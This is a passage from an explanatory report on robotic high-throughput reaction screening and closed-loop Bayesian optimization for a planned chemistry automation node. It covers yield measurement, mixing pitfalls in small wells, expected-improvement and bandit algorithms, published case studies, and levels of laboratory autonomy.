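A 96-well plate has 8 rows and 12 columns, so it has exactly one well for each combination of the 8 solvents and 12 ligands from the earlier nickel example, with everything else held constant. Unchained Labs' *Unleashing high-throughput reaction screening* (2021) lays out a similar plate and includes a well with a condition already known to work. If that well fails too, the chemist should suspect a problem with the plate before concluding that the new conditions don't work.

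Someone first has to turn the request into machine instructions. On a Big Kahuna, the chemist enters the design in one program, and a second program runs it. *Thinking outside the library* (Le Vaillant, Gromat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable robot at the drug-discovery company Iktos that needed 11 data files for each run. The team tried extracting procedures from patents with a language model, but they were unsure how far to trust the results and whether the robot could carry them out, so they wrote 130 templates, each with approved ingredients and a range of temperatures and times. A chemist then checked each reaction and picked a template for it, which took about a minute.

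The next job is weighing, and some doses are smaller than the 0.5 mg minimum that Unchained Labs lists for powders on the Big Kahuna. For example, a well with 10 micromoles of an aryl bromide (about 2 mg) and one nickel atom for every ten molecules of that substrate needs about 0.2 mg of a common nickel salt. The usual solution is to weigh out a larger amount once, dissolve it and divide the liquid among the wells. This also saves time, because the balance can take up to 22 seconds to respond, so weighing one powder separately into 96 wells could mean 35 minutes of waiting for the balance.

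Stock solutions have to stay stable while the robot works, or the last wells will differ from the first. In a Merck screen that Christensen and colleagues describe, chemists kept the substrate, a strong base and a third ingredient in separate solutions. The robot combined the substrate and base, waited a set time and then added the third ingredient.

Air and moisture can ruin many of these reactions, so the robot often works inside an enclosure filled with an inert gas such as nitrogen. At Bristol Myers Squibb, one ingredient absorbed water from the air during weighing, and the results of the automated runs had a standard deviation of 60% of the average. Weighing that ingredient in a sealed glovebox reduced the figure to 19%.

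The robot then heats or cools the plate while small magnets stir the wells. Unchained Labs' *Reaction screening* offers a separate temperature for each plate, so all the wells in a plate normally share one. Testing three temperatures therefore takes three plates, and a program that chooses experiments has to account for this limit.

To compare the wells fairly, the chemist has to stop every reaction after the same time. For some reactions, the robot can do this by adding an acid. It then draws a small sample from each well and dilutes it. If the reaction hasn't stopped, the samples keep changing while they wait for the instrument. At two minutes per measurement, the last sample from a 96-well plate waits more than three hours. Christensen and colleagues show that the starting materials of a palladium reaction kept decomposing in stored samples.

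### From a chromatogram to a yield

Most laboratories measure such samples by liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry. A pump pushes the sample through a packed tube, called a column, and different substances come out at different times. A detector records how much ultraviolet light each one absorbs, producing a chart of peaks called a chromatogram. The mass spectrometer measures the masses of the molecules in each peak, so the chemist can tell which peak is probably the product.

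The area of a peak depends on the amount of the substance, but also on how strongly it absorbs light and how much liquid the needle picked up. Chemists correct for both by adding a known amount of an unreactive compound, the internal standard, to every well. They also calibrate the detector with a mixture of pure product and standard in known amounts. If *A* is a peak area and *n* an amount, the calibration gives a constant *k*:

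*k* = (*A*product / *A*standard) ÷ (*n*product / *n*standard)

Suppose equal amounts of product and standard give peak areas of 1,500 and 1,000, so *k* is 1.5. A well that could yield at most 10 micromoles of product then receives 5 micromoles of standard, and the areas are 1,200 and 800, which is also a ratio of 1.5. Dividing by *k* gives one molecule of product for each molecule of standard, so the well contains 5 micromoles of product and the yield is 50%. If the needle had picked up a third less liquid, both peaks would have shrunk by a third and the calculated yield would be the same. Without the calibration, the chemist would have treated 1.5 as the ratio of molecules and reported a yield of 75%.

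Many screens skip both corrections and report only the product's share of the total peak area. Le Vaillant and colleagues had 12 of their products purified, so the peak areas can be compared with the yields after purification. A product with 93% of the peak area gave a yield of 28%, while one with 76% gave 48%. Of two products with 100% of the area, one gave a yield of 10% and the other gave nothing usable. Purification loses material, so the yields in the vials were probably higher, but the peak areas were still a poor guide to which reactions would give the most product.

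Calibration requires a pure sample of the product, which someone has to make or buy. That is a small burden when the Chemistry Node is optimizing one reaction, because the same sample works for every plate. It is impractical when screening thousands of different products, and impossible for a product nobody has made before. The node's yield measurements should therefore be more trustworthy in optimization than in discovery.

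### The robots in La Jolla and Los Angeles

The Big Kahuna is a work surface with a robotic arm that moves vials and plates between stations. The stations can include powder and liquid dispensers, a balance with a camera, a device that puts on and removes caps, and blocks for heating and stirring. The machine is about 1.6 meters wide and weighs 300 kg. With an enclosure, it is 1.9 meters wide, 2.2 meters tall and twice as heavy.

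UCLA's two robots are a smaller model, the Junior. According to Unchained Labs' *Workflow Guide Junior for Small Molecule* (2021), a Junior with an enclosure is about 1.05 meters wide and weighs 150 kg, but its balance has the same listed repeatability as the Big Kahuna's. The robot in the 2018 NIH grant to Scripps Research was also a Junior, which Grantome lists under the older name Freeslate Jr.

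Many of the Big Kahuna's features are options, so knowing the model says little about what the one at Scripps Research can do.

| Function | Big Kahuna, as sold | Juniors at UCLA | Documented at Scripps Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest powder dose | 0.5 mg | 1 mg | No figure |
| Vessels | Vials of 1–125 mL; standard plates | From 2 wells of 125 mL to 96 wells of 1 mL | Vials |
| Inert atmosphere | Available | Yes | Not stated |
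| Reactions under pressure | Up to 96, or 8 with sampling | Yes, with sampling | 8 with sampling, on the Junior in the 2018 grant |
| Light-driven reactions | No lamp listed | Yes | Not stated |
| Analysis | Connects to liquid and gas chromatographs | Liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry | "Analytical instrumentation", type not stated |

The lack of information about light matters most, because the node's first reactions may well be driven by light. Scripps Research could buy a light source from another company or send that work to UCLA, but it hasn't announced plans to do either.

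Repeated readings on the standard balance scatter by about 0.15 mg, which is 30% of a 0.5 mg dose. The high-sensitivity version reduces the scatter to about 0.04 mg, or 8%. A laboratory with the standard balance would have good reason to weigh larger amounts and use stock solutions.

### What changes when reactions shrink

The best-known demonstration of very small reactions is a 2015 Merck study, annotated by Science in the Classroom. Merck had found that one type of coupling gave no product in 55% of 2,149 attempts, all in the last steps of making drug leads.

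To test more conditions on each failure, Merck's chemists borrowed a liquid-handling robot from biology. The robot works best with liquids that don't evaporate and contain no solids, so they changed the chemistry to suit it. They found catalysts and bases that worked at room temperature and dissolved in dimethyl sulfoxide, a solvent that evaporates slowly. Each reaction was a one-microliter drop in a plate with 1,536 wells.

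The team tested 96 combinations in both stirred glass vials and unstirred wells, and the same ones succeeded in each. When they repeated the best conditions at 3,000 times the scale, the yields were at least 68%. They then tried to make 96 complex molecules. The first set of conditions produced 54 of them, and small-scale screening found conditions for another 21.

Stevens, Palmer and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Factors to Consider for Synthesis in 1536-Well Plates*. They tried to join 8 amines to 87 acids, a very common type of reaction, in wells holding 5 microliters. With the amines as trifluoroacetic acid salts, 74% of the wells contained no product. With the same amines in their free form, 63% of the wells had product making up more than half of the peak area, which in this system meant roughly complete conversion. But examples of both forms all reacted completely when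 the team tested them in stirred vials at 310 times the scale.

The main problem was poor mixing. Spinning or shaking the plate helped only a little. The test reactions went to completion when the robot drew up and expelled the liquid three times with every addition. Adding the base early and waiting three minutes also helped. The solvent mattered too. If mixing were the whole explanation, thinner solvents should have done better, but they did not do so consistently.

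Both teams used a Mosquito robot. Merck's chemists had it collect all the ingredients in one pipette tip and release them as a single drop, which mixed them. Stevens and colleagues originally had it add the ingredients to the well one after another. That difference and Merck's choice of fully soluble reactions probably explain part of the gap between the two results.

A false failure like this could mislead any model trained on the data. Without the stirred vials for comparison, a model would have predicted that these salts hardly react. The risk should be smaller on the node's equipment, which handles larger volumes and can stir them. UCLA lists 1 microliter as the smallest liquid dose for its Juniors, while Stevens and colleagues added one ingredient in 0.13-microliter doses. Machines of this type are built for reactions larger than those in a 1,536-well plate but smaller than those in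 an ordinary flask.

### Where the robots need help

**Sticky or clumping solids.** Machines can dispense free-flowing powders. Many dispensers release powder through an opening at the bottom of a container, and a clump can interrupt the flow until the device aborts. Dispensers that push powder out of a narrow tube handle sticky and oily solids better. Static is another problem, which Imperial College London's *robotic reactor platforms* reduce with an ionizer. A person often weighs difficult or unfamiliar solids. At Iktos, chemists or an outside supplier weigh every building block into a barcoded vial, so the robot only has to dissolve it. The Chemistry Node will probably also need someone to weigh the rare substrates that remote users mail in.

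Chemists often avoid **volatile solvents**. Diethyl ether evaporates easily, and dichloromethane is so dense that robots have trouble dispensing it accurately. Christensen and colleagues mention substitutes, but if chemists leave a solvent out of a search, they can't learn that it was the best one. Such a choice may have hurt the Iktos team's results. All 14 of its reactions of one type failed in dimethylacetamide, which evaporates slowly. The team then switched to dichloromethane, used more of the reducing agent and took it from a new batch, and 11 of the 14 worked. Because the team made all three changes at once, the solvent's contribution is unknown, but the robot could evidently handle dichloromethane well enough.

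A machine can provide the light for a reaction, but a person has to check that every well on the plate gets the same amount. In the nickel and iridium reaction that Ben-Tal and Lloyd-Jones studied, the speed was proportional to the brightness. A well with 20% less light would run 20% slower. If the chemist stopped the reactions before they finished, a good ligand in a dim corner could look worse than a mediocre one in the middle. The chemist can check for this by running the same reaction in all 96 wells and mapping the yields. UCLA has a unit for light-driven reactions but gives no figure for how evenly it lights a plate.

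**Gases under pressure.** Machines handle pressurized gases better than people do. The Big Kahuna has an optional eight-reactor module, like the one in the 2018 grant, that works at up to 400 psi, about 27 times atmospheric pressure. It can take samples without releasing the gas, which matters because, according to Grantome, disturbing the pressurized atmosphere often deactivates the catalyst. Each reactor needs at least 5 mL of liquid, far more than a well in a 96-well plate can hold, so the module suits a few detailed studies of plentiful substrates. For broader searches, Unchained Labs' *Big Kahuna Process Chemistry Brochure* (2021) lists a reactor for 96 experiments at up to 200 bar, but it mentions sampling during the reaction only for the eight-reactor module.

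**Work-up and purification.** Work-up removes things like salts and leftover reagents after a reaction, and purification separates the product from whatever remains. Screens mostly avoid both because chromatography can measure the product in a crude mixture. Iktos sent its 12 samples to an outside company and waited about three weeks. Ten came back at least 90% pure, in amounts from 1.1 to 14.5 mg.

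Machines can do more of this work than they usually do. UCLA's *High Throughput Synthesis and Catalysis Facility* has a chromatograph that can collect the separated products. In Unchained Labs' *Automation Open House* (2026), Kaori Sasaki of the drug company Daiichi Sankyo describes a more complete system, built around a Big Kahuna, that also handles work-up, purification and analysis. Scripps Research has not announced anything similar. It would need such equipment, or people to do the same work, if Orzolek's "end product" is to be a purified substance.

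People also have to deal with breakdowns. In one mobile robot system that Christensen and colleagues cite, liquid dispensing and the sealing of caps caused more than 60% of the errors. They warn against programs that ignore an error and carry on, because nobody can then trust the data. New users also need training. UCLA allows about a week to teach them both the hardware and the software, although its staff will also run a whole screen for a user.

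### Throughput and the time one cycle takes

Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory completes in a given period. Cycle time is the time from choosing a set of experiments to having results that can guide the next set. A laboratory with high throughput can still learn slowly if its cycle time is long.

In Merck's first experiment with 1,536 reactions, the robot added the ingredients in 30 minutes, but the reactions ran for 22 hours, sampling took 1 hour and the measurements took 52. The full results took more than three days, an average of about 490 reactions a day. For the second experiment, the chemists cut the reaction time to 2 hours and the measurements to about 2.5. Only this version fits the famous claim of more than 1,500 experiments in less than a day.

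Much of the time saved came from measuring less. The instrument checked only for the mass of the expected product, and the team pooled samples from four wells whose products had different masses. This works for finding a known target but not for discovering new reactions. The team still used the slower method to confirm its best results.

Measurement is less of a problem with 96 wells, because it takes only about three hours. If setting up the plate takes two hours and the reaction runs overnight for 16, one cycle lasts about 21 hours. More heating stations would let the laboratory run more plates at once, but they wouldn't shorten a 16-hour reaction. Some of the reactions run by Bucci and colleagues needed a second portion of catalyst a day after the first, so a cycle for those reactions would take more than a day even with a perfect robot.

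In its slides for applicants, NSF described shortening experiment cycles "by orders of magnitude". For slow reactions, the node can achieve that only if most of the time currently goes to waiting for people, deliveries or instruments. A robot that completed one round of experiments every day, including weekends, would be about seven times as fast as a chemist who manages one a week, which is less than one order of magnitude.

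## Closed loop: how the next experiment is chosen

In a closed loop, an algorithm uses measured results to choose the next experiments. Robots or people run them, and the new results go back to the algorithm. Scripps Research plans to use robots, but chemists did much of the laboratory work by hand in some of the best-known studies of the method.

Older methods fix the experiments in advance. In a fixed screen, such as the earlier plate of 12 ligands and 8 solvents, the chemist fills every well and keeps the combination with the highest yield. In a designed experiment, the chemist spreads a set number of runs across the search space according to a statistical plan, then fits an equation to the results to predict the best conditions. This makes each run more informative, but the plan doesn't change as results come in. If the first ten runs show that one solvent ruins the reaction, the rest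 of the plan still includes that solvent, whereas a closed loop can drop it after the first round.

### Bayesian optimization, step by step

Sunthetics and Doyle's group both use Bayesian optimization, which is common in closed loops but not essential to them. *Harnessing Selectivity in CO2 Hydrogenation*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers have also designed catalysts successfully with genetic algorithms and even random search.

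The chemist first lists the ingredients and settings she is willing to try, and the program turns every combination into a row of numbers. Temperature and concentration are numbers already. The simplest code for ligands, called one-hot encoding, has one column per ligand, with a 1 for the ligand in the vial and a 0 for the others. This makes all ligands equally different. The program can instead describe each ligand by calculated properties, such as the charge on a particular atom or the space the ligand fills around the metal. Similar ligands then have similar numbers, so a result with one helps to predict the others.

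A statistical model called a Gaussian process next predicts the yield of every untested combination, on the assumption that similar conditions give similar yields. Each prediction has a mean *m* and an uncertainty *s*, which is a standard deviation. A case with a single result shows how this works. Suppose that the model starts from a yield of 30% for every combination, with an uncertainty of 20 points, and that the first experiment gives 60%. If *r* is the assumed correlation between the tested combination and an untested one, and measurement error is negligible, the new prediction is:

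*m* = 30 + *r*(60 − 30) and *s* = 20√(1 − *r*²)

For a combination very similar to the tested one (*r* = 0.9), the predicted yield rises to 57% and the uncertainty falls to about 9 points. For a much less similar one (*r* = 0.2), the predicted yield is 36% and the uncertainty is still almost 20 points.

An acquisition rule then turns *m* and *s* into one score for each candidate. A popular rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best yield so far, *f*, if every failure to beat it counted as zero:

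Expected improvement = (*m* − *f*)Φ(*z*) + *s*φ(*z*), where *z* = (*m* − *f*)/*s*

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*, which equals the chance of beating *f*. Suppose the best yield so far is 60% and two candidates remain.

| Candidate | *m* | *s* | *z* | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
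| A | 62 | 2 | 1 | 84% | (2 × 0.841) + (2 × 0.242) ≈ 2.2 |
| B | 55 | 15 | −0.33 | 37% | (−5 × 0.369) + (15 × 0.377) ≈ 3.8 |

Candidate A will probably beat the record, but only by two or three points. Candidate B probably won't, but if it does, the average gain is about ten points. The algorithm therefore chooses B. Specialists call choosing a candidate like A exploitation and choosing one like B exploration.

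A robot can run many vials at once, but the combinations with the highest scores are often nearly identical, so running all of them would waste vials. To avoid this, the program can choose B and temporarily treat its predicted yield of 55% as a real result. This reduces the uncertainty around B and lowers the scores of similar combinations, so the next choice is likely to be a different kind of combination. The program repeats this until the batch is full.

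The real results then replace the temporary ones, and the model is ready for another round. If B gives 75%, the record rises to 75% and A's score drops to almost zero. If B gives 30%, the predictions for similar candidates fall and A becomes the better candidate. The chemist stops when the yield is good enough or no longer improves, or when she runs out of material.

Larger batches use experiments less efficiently, because the algorithm selects more reactions before it receives any results, but with a robot they save time. At the earlier estimate of 21 hours per cycle, ten rounds of five reactions take almost nine days and use 50 portions of substrate. Five full plates take less than four and a half days but use 480 portions. Smaller batches are better for a remote user who mails in a few milligrams of a rare substrate.

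### The algorithm against 50 chemists

The best-known test of Bayesian optimization in synthetic chemistry came from Doyle's group, then at Princeton, and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (2021), Shields, Stevens and colleagues studied a palladium reaction used to make one of the company's compounds. They chose 12 ligands, 4 bases, 4 solvents, 3 temperatures and 3 concentrations, and ran all 1,728 combinations in the laboratory.

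They then turned the results into an online game. The 50 players included process chemists, medicinal chemists, engineers, professors and graduate students. On each simulated working day, a player chose five experiments and received their measured yields. Players had up to 20 days, or 100 experiments, and could not use books or online searches. The algorithm played 50 games, also in batches of five, and started each game with five random experiments.

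The chemists started ahead of the algorithm, with the best yield in their first batch averaging about 15 percentage points higher than in a random batch. The algorithm's average overtook theirs within three batches, and its lead was statistically significant after the fifth. Every run of the algorithm found the best yield, typically within 50 experiments, or less than 3% of the search space. Only 28 of the 50 chemists came within 1% of that yield. The three best sets of conditions all used an unconventional ligand, CgMe-PPh, which chemists who preferred familiar ligands could easily overlook.

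Part of the gap came from players who stopped early, often because they thought they had already found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues calculated a generous upper limit for human performance by assuming that everyone who quit would have reached 100% in the next batch. Under that assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic, the players' average no longer differed significantly from the algorithm's. This shows that some of the algorithm's advantage came from continuing to run experiments after players had quit. A chemist could gain some of the same benefit by running all her allotted experiments.

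The group also compared the algorithm with statistically designed experiments on six reactions from the literature, allowing 50 experiments per attempt. According to Nature's *Peer Review File* (2021), the algorithm's worst attempt ended no more than 5 points below the best possible yield. The worst attempts with two kinds of statistical design ended as much as 15 or 16 points below it. Such designs work best for variables with a natural order, such as temperature, but these six reactions mostly required choosing among ligands, bases and other ingredients.

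The software is free and open source. The group followed it in 2022 with a version that handles several goals at once and has a web application, according to C-CAS's publication list. So Doyle's side of the partnership already has a tool that overlaps with what Sunthetics will provide.

### Conditions that suit many substrates

The 2021 study looked for the best conditions for one pair of starting materials, but chemists who publish a new method usually want conditions that work for many. Doyle's group took up that problem in *Identifying general reaction conditions by bandit optimization* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024).

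The name comes from a gambling problem in which a player with a limited number of coins faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with different unknown payouts, and has to find the best machine without spending too much on the others. In the chemical version, each set of conditions is a machine, each substrate tried under those conditions is a coin, and the yield is the payout. One family of algorithms scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player tries that machine more often. The player then picks the machine with the highest score.

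The team tested 24 ligands on each of 64 pairs of starting materials, or 1,536 reactions, using a palladium reaction similar to the one in the game. A chemist who tested all the ligands on one pair and kept the winner could have ended up with any of 12 ligands, depending on the pair. Triphenylphosphine, for example, was the best ligand for several products but averaged only 32% across all 64, compared with 46% for the best general ligand. CgMe-PPh, the winner in the 2021 game, came fourth with 43%. In simulations with 200 experiments, the bandit algorithm chose one of the five best ligands 85% of the time, while a strategy that tested all the ligands equally did so 71% of the time.

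The team then used the method on two reactions without knowing the results in advance. One joined an acid to ten different anilines, a class of weakly reactive amines, under 96 conditions. The algorithm used results from 120 of the 960 possible reactions. The researchers later ran the rest as a check and found that it had correctly ranked the four best pairs of activator and base and identified nine of the top ten. The pair it missed, HATU with DIPEA, is one of the most widely used in chemistry. The team had dropped HATU after 40 experiments because its early results looked poor.

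The other reaction attached a carbon chain to a phenol. The conditions the algorithm chose were at least comparable to two of Bristol Myers Squibb's usual methods on 10 of 11 new combinations, but their average yield across the 11 was only about 19%, compared with 12% and 9% for the usual methods. The most general conditions in a search space can still give low yields, and a medicinal chemist who needs one particular molecule may do better to optimize that reaction separately.

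### A loop for linked catalysts

The closest published precedent for the Chemistry Node's first problem is *Sequential closed-loop Bayesian optimization as a guide for organic molecular metallophotocatalyst formulation* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2024). The team aimed to replace the usual iridium photocatalyst with a cheaper organic one in the six-step nickel reaction described earlier, with an amino acid as the carboxylic acid.

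The researchers ran two closed loops, one after the other. For the first, they listed 560 organic molecules that they could in principle make from 20 building blocks of one type and 28 of another. They described each molecule by 16 calculated properties, such as how it absorbs light and how readily it accepts an electron. They then made and tested six molecules spread across the list, and the best gave a yield of 39%.

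A Gaussian process trained on those six results then proposed 12 molecules per round. Its acquisition rule, which was simpler than expected improvement, scored each molecule as *m* + β*s*, where a larger β puts more weight on uncertainty. In the earlier example, candidate A would score higher with β = 0.5 (63 to 62.5), but B would score higher with β = 1 (70 to 64). The team used 12 different values of β in each round, so every batch included both molecules predicted to perform well and molecules whose performance was more uncertain.

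Chemists chose which of the algorithm's proposed molecules to make, partly based on which starting materials they could get. After seven rounds and 55 molecules in total, the best yield was 67%. As a check, the team made 15 other molecules selected only for their structural variety, and the best yield among those was 32%. This result supports the algorithm, but the check involved far fewer molecules than the 49 the loop had added.

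In the second loop, the researchers combined 18 of the molecules with different nickel ligands and amounts of nickel, which made 4,500 possible sets of conditions. They tested 107 of these and reached a yield of 88%, which is competitive with iridium catalysts.

The node could copy the second loop fairly directly, since it consists of mixing known ingredients in different proportions. The first would be much harder to automate because every candidate has to be synthesized and purified before testing.

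Li and colleagues optimized the molecules first and the nickel conditions afterward. This kept both searches small, but every molecule in the first loop was tested with the same standard nickel mixture. A photocatalyst that needed a different ligand could have scored badly and missed the second loop. When two catalytic cycles depend on each other, a search that varies both catalysts from the start is less likely to miss a good combination but needs more experiments.

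### Whole plates at a time

Robots have run closed loops on single reactions for years. According to *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization*, a 2023 review, Hein and colleagues used a closed loop to vary the ligand, amounts and temperature in a Suzuki coupling, which joins two carbon fragments using a boron compound. The yield of the desired product rose from 30% to 73% in 161 experiments.

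Most such work used batches of 16 experiments or fewer. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes Minerva, a program that the Swiss drug company Roche and the university EPFL built for full 96-well plates. Minerva starts with a plate of combinations spread evenly across the search space, then uses a Gaussian process to choose each new plate. It can optimise for two goals at once, such as a high yield and few by-products.

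Minerva also excludes temperatures above a solvent's boiling point and dangerous mixtures, such as sodium hydride with dimethyl sulfoxide. Roche's equipment has four heating stations, so the team allowed only two temperatures per batch. In simulations, Minerva still found good conditions when restricted to one temperature per batch, the usual limit for a single plate on a Big Kahuna.

The main test was a difficult nickel-catalyzed Suzuki coupling with 88,000 possible sets of conditions. Chemists designed two plates of reactions and found no successful conditions. Minerva found conditions that gave a 76% yield, measured by peak area. The comparison was probably uneven, though, because the whole study included 1,632 reactions, enough for 17 plates, and Minerva likely had more than two for this problem.

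The team also optimized two reactions used to make drug ingredients, one with nickel and one with palladium, and found several conditions for each with yields above 95% by peak area. For one of the reactions, Minerva led to a better large-scale process in four weeks, compared with six months for an earlier development campaign. This is the best evidence that a closed loop can save a company time, but it is only one case, and the Minerva campaign may have benefited from knowledge gained in the earlier one.

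Philippe Schwaller of EPFL told the Swiss magazine Horizons that the code, reactions and measurements are freely accessible. The node's partners could therefore try Minerva on their own plates, or compare SuntheticsML with it on the published data.

### Beyond a fixed list

All these algorithms choose from a list that people wrote. *Inverse Molecular Design for the Discovery of Organic Energy Transfer Photocatalysts* (Schlosser, Rendel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a generative model, which proposes new molecular structures. Machine-learning predictions and fast approximate simulations steer the model toward promising ones. It rediscovered known photocatalysts and also explored unfamiliar structures. The node could not simply adopt the results, because these photocatalysts transfer energy, while those in the six-step nickel reaction transfer electrons. It could, however, use the same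 approach to add candidates to a list like the one Li and colleagues drew up.

Language models can bring published research into the choice of experiments. *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting*, a 2026 review, describes a platform called CRESt that does this in a search for catalysts made of several elements. CRESt converts text from the scientific literature into numbers and combines them with data on each catalyst's composition and microscopic structure. It then applies Bayesian optimization to the combined data to choose experiments for a robot.

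A language model could also propose reaction conditions directly, for example those for the first plate. When Shields and colleagues started their algorithm from the first choices of the players in the 2021 game instead of random ones, it began with better yields but made almost the same progress later on. As a rough guide, a language model that merely matched those chemists might therefore save only a round or two.

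A language model could be more valuable earlier, when the chemist lists the ingredients. An algorithm can recover from a poor first plate, but it will never find a ligand that isn't on the list. A model that has processed thousands of papers on nickel chemistry might suggest ligands that a chemist at a small college has never heard of. Testing one extra ligand in each round would take up only a few wells.

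### Are five data points enough?

Academic groups have started from about as few data points as the five that Pulse 2.0 mentions for Sunthetics' software. Shields and colleagues used five, and Li and colleagues used six. *Adaptive Optimization of Chemical Reactions with Minimal Experimental Information* describes LabMate.AI, a program that needs only 0.03–0.04% of the search space as input. For the 13,824 combinations in the earlier nickel example, that would be four to six experiments.

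Five results reveal little about a search space of that size. Even if each ingredient had a fixed effect on the yield, whatever it was combined with, an equation for the nickel example would need 33 numbers, one for a baseline and 32 for the effects of changing each ingredient or temperature. Allowing every pair of variables to interact, as linked cycles probably require, would add 388 more.

Five experiments can also include at most 5 of the 12 ligands, leaving at least seven untested. With one-hot encoding, the model would predict the same yield for all the untested ligands under otherwise identical conditions. To predict different yields, it would need outside information, such as the ligands' calculated properties.

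That information helps, but not reliably. After the 2021 game, Shields and colleagues trained models on all 1,728 results and used them to predict the yields with two new ligands. For one ligand, the best model's predictions were close to the measurements. For the other, every model did poorly, mostly by predicting yields that were too high, although the best conditions were still among the top predictions. Since even 1,728 results didn't guarantee a good prediction for a new ligand, five results can't be expected to.

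Some of the remaining knowledge comes from the chemist, who leaves out ingredients that are unlikely to work. Some is in the model's settings, which determine how quickly the predicted yield changes as conditions change. Shields and colleagues tuned these settings on six earlier reactions before the game. A program can also learn from data on related reactions, and according to Pulse 2.0, the node's platform is expected to include models trained on chemical reactivity data. But *Adaptive experimentation and optimization in organic chemistry* (Schweidtmann and Schwaller, 2025) lists the transfer of knowledge between areas of chemistry among the field's remaining difficulties.

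Sunthetics appears to combine small datasets with chemical knowledge too. NSF gave $1 million to a small-business project that closely matches the company's work, for October 2023 to September 2026. The project aimed to combine machine learning with chemistry knowledge, focusing on choosing solvents that are effective and less harmful to the environment. Its initial goals also included saving up to 95% of time and resources, but that figure is not a measured result.

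The claim about five data points doesn't distinguish the product much, since a Gaussian process can make predictions from even one result. Users need to know how many experiments the program takes to reach a good yield, and how many another method would have taken. In the academic studies, the total was typically about 50 for a search with ready-made ingredients and a batch size of five, and more than 100 for the second loop run by Li and colleagues. Without a named baseline, Sunthetics' two- to sixfold savings can't be converted into numbers of experiments. The partners could make the comparison without new experiments by running SuntheticsML on the 1,728 published results from the game, where the scores of 50 chemists and Doyle's algorithm are already available.

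### Objections

One of Nature's referees recommended rejecting the 2021 paper, with 33 numbered criticisms. Several of them apply to the whole field.

**The tests use results from finished experiments.** The referee argued that it made little sense to test a search algorithm on a reaction whose 1,728 results were already known, since such an algorithm is meant to avoid running every experiment. The authors replied that only a complete set of results allows a fair statistical test. Without one, nobody could run the algorithm 50 times from different starting points or know whether it had found the best yield.

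They also added two new optimizations, with 180,000 and 312,500 possible sets of conditions. With only a few dozen experiments each time, the algorithm raised the yield of one reaction to 99%, compared with 60% under Bristol Myers Squibb's standard conditions, and the yield of the other to 69%, compared with 36% under conditions that Doyle's group had published. These results answer much of the objection, but they don't show that the algorithm did better than a chemist would have. The standard conditions had not been tuned for these substrates, and a chemist with the same few dozen experiments might have improved on them too.

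Minerva's simulations are less like laboratory work than the 2021 game, because they use predicted yields instead of measured ones. Sin and colleagues had too few real results to fill several plates, so they trained models on existing data and treated the predictions as the "true" yields. Real reactions probably have more abrupt failures than such a model would predict, so the plates Roche ran are better evidence than the simulations.

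**People choose the search space.** The referee also objected that experts had picked the 12 ligands in the game. Because of what they knew about the mechanism, the experts had left out all ligands that bind the metal at two points. The researchers replied that they had designed the software to work with an expert. If the expert leaves out something essential, they wrote, the search will stall at a disappointing yield, which is a sign to widen the search space.

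That signal is easy to miss because a chemist can't tell whether a disappointing yield, such as the 57% at which Bucci and colleagues got stuck, means the search has stalled or is the best the reaction can do. In Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021), Shields claimed only that the algorithm avoids a chemist's biases "within a space".

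The bandit method depends even more on the list. In UCLA's *Accelerating the discovery of general reaction conditions via machine learning*, Jason Wang explains that the method can't evaluate thousands of conditions on a normal budget, so experts still have to filter them first. Remote users of the Chemistry Node who have no experience with catalysis will therefore need help before the loop begins. Staff could offer standard lists of ligands and solvents for common reactions. These would save users time, but everyone's searches would miss the same options.

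**Noise distorts the algorithm's estimates.** Suppose the best yield in the earlier example is really 60%, but the instrument reads 68%. With *f* = 68, the expected improvement of candidate A falls from 2.2 to almost zero, and that of B from 3.8 to 1.6. One bad reading can therefore change which experiments the algorithm runs and lead the chemist to stop too soon.

Random errors like this are manageable. When Sin and colleagues added noise to their simulations, with a standard deviation of up to 10, Minerva's performance fell only somewhat. Li and colleagues ran every test three times and averaged the results, which reduces random error by about 40% but triples the number of reactions.

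Errors that repeat, like the false failures in the poorly mixed 1,536-well plates, are more dangerous because averaging doesn't remove them. Minerva's noise tests don't cover such errors. The node would best guard against them by rerunning a few of the failures, as well as the successes, in larger stirred vials.

A loop that scores only the yield of an expected product doesn't discover new reactions, but a search for better conditions can still turn up something new. Li and colleagues' loop discovered new catalysts for a known type of reaction, since only one of the 560 molecules they considered had already been reported as a photocatalyst.

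A loop that looks for new reactions needs a different score. Granda (2018) describes a robot that explored mixtures of 18 starting chemicals, two or three at a time, which gives 969 possible experiments. An algorithm learned to distinguish mixtures that reacted from those that did not, without any information about the expected product. The Chemistry Node could do the same by looking for any large change in a chromatogram, although chemists would still have to work out what had formed.

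## Autonomous: which decisions are left to people

An automated laboratory needs instructions, such as "heat vial 14 to 60 °C for ten minutes", whereas an autonomous one can start from a goal, such as "get the aspirin yield above 90% with no more than 40 vials", and work out which vials to prepare. In *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (2023), Canty, Koscher and colleagues reserve the word "autonomy" for systems that use feedback to decide how to act.

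A laboratory can be fully automated without being autonomous, because a robot that follows a complete script makes no decisions. People can also do physical work in an autonomous system, as in Li and colleagues' loop, where chemists made the molecules that an algorithm had proposed.

Remote control is also distinct from autonomy. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, describe cloud laboratories as services that sell remote-control access to experiments. A remote user may still choose every experiment. The service due by the end of the Chemistry Node's second year could be of this kind.

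### Levels of autonomy

*Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale from L0 to L5, modeled on the one for self-driving cars. The scale rates five activities: carrying out the experiment, processing the data with standard calculations, interpreting the data with knowledge of the field, deciding what to do next, and passing information between these steps. Each level sets a minimum for all five, so the least automated activity limits the laboratory's level. Up to L2, machines assist people. From L3, machines interpret the data and decide what to do next, and people step in only when necessary.

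In one battery laboratory, software did all the analysis and chose the next tests. The researchers rate it at only L2 because people had to put the cells into the test machine and start and stop each run. They rate another laboratory at L3 because it could complete a whole run without help, although people had to refill its liquids.

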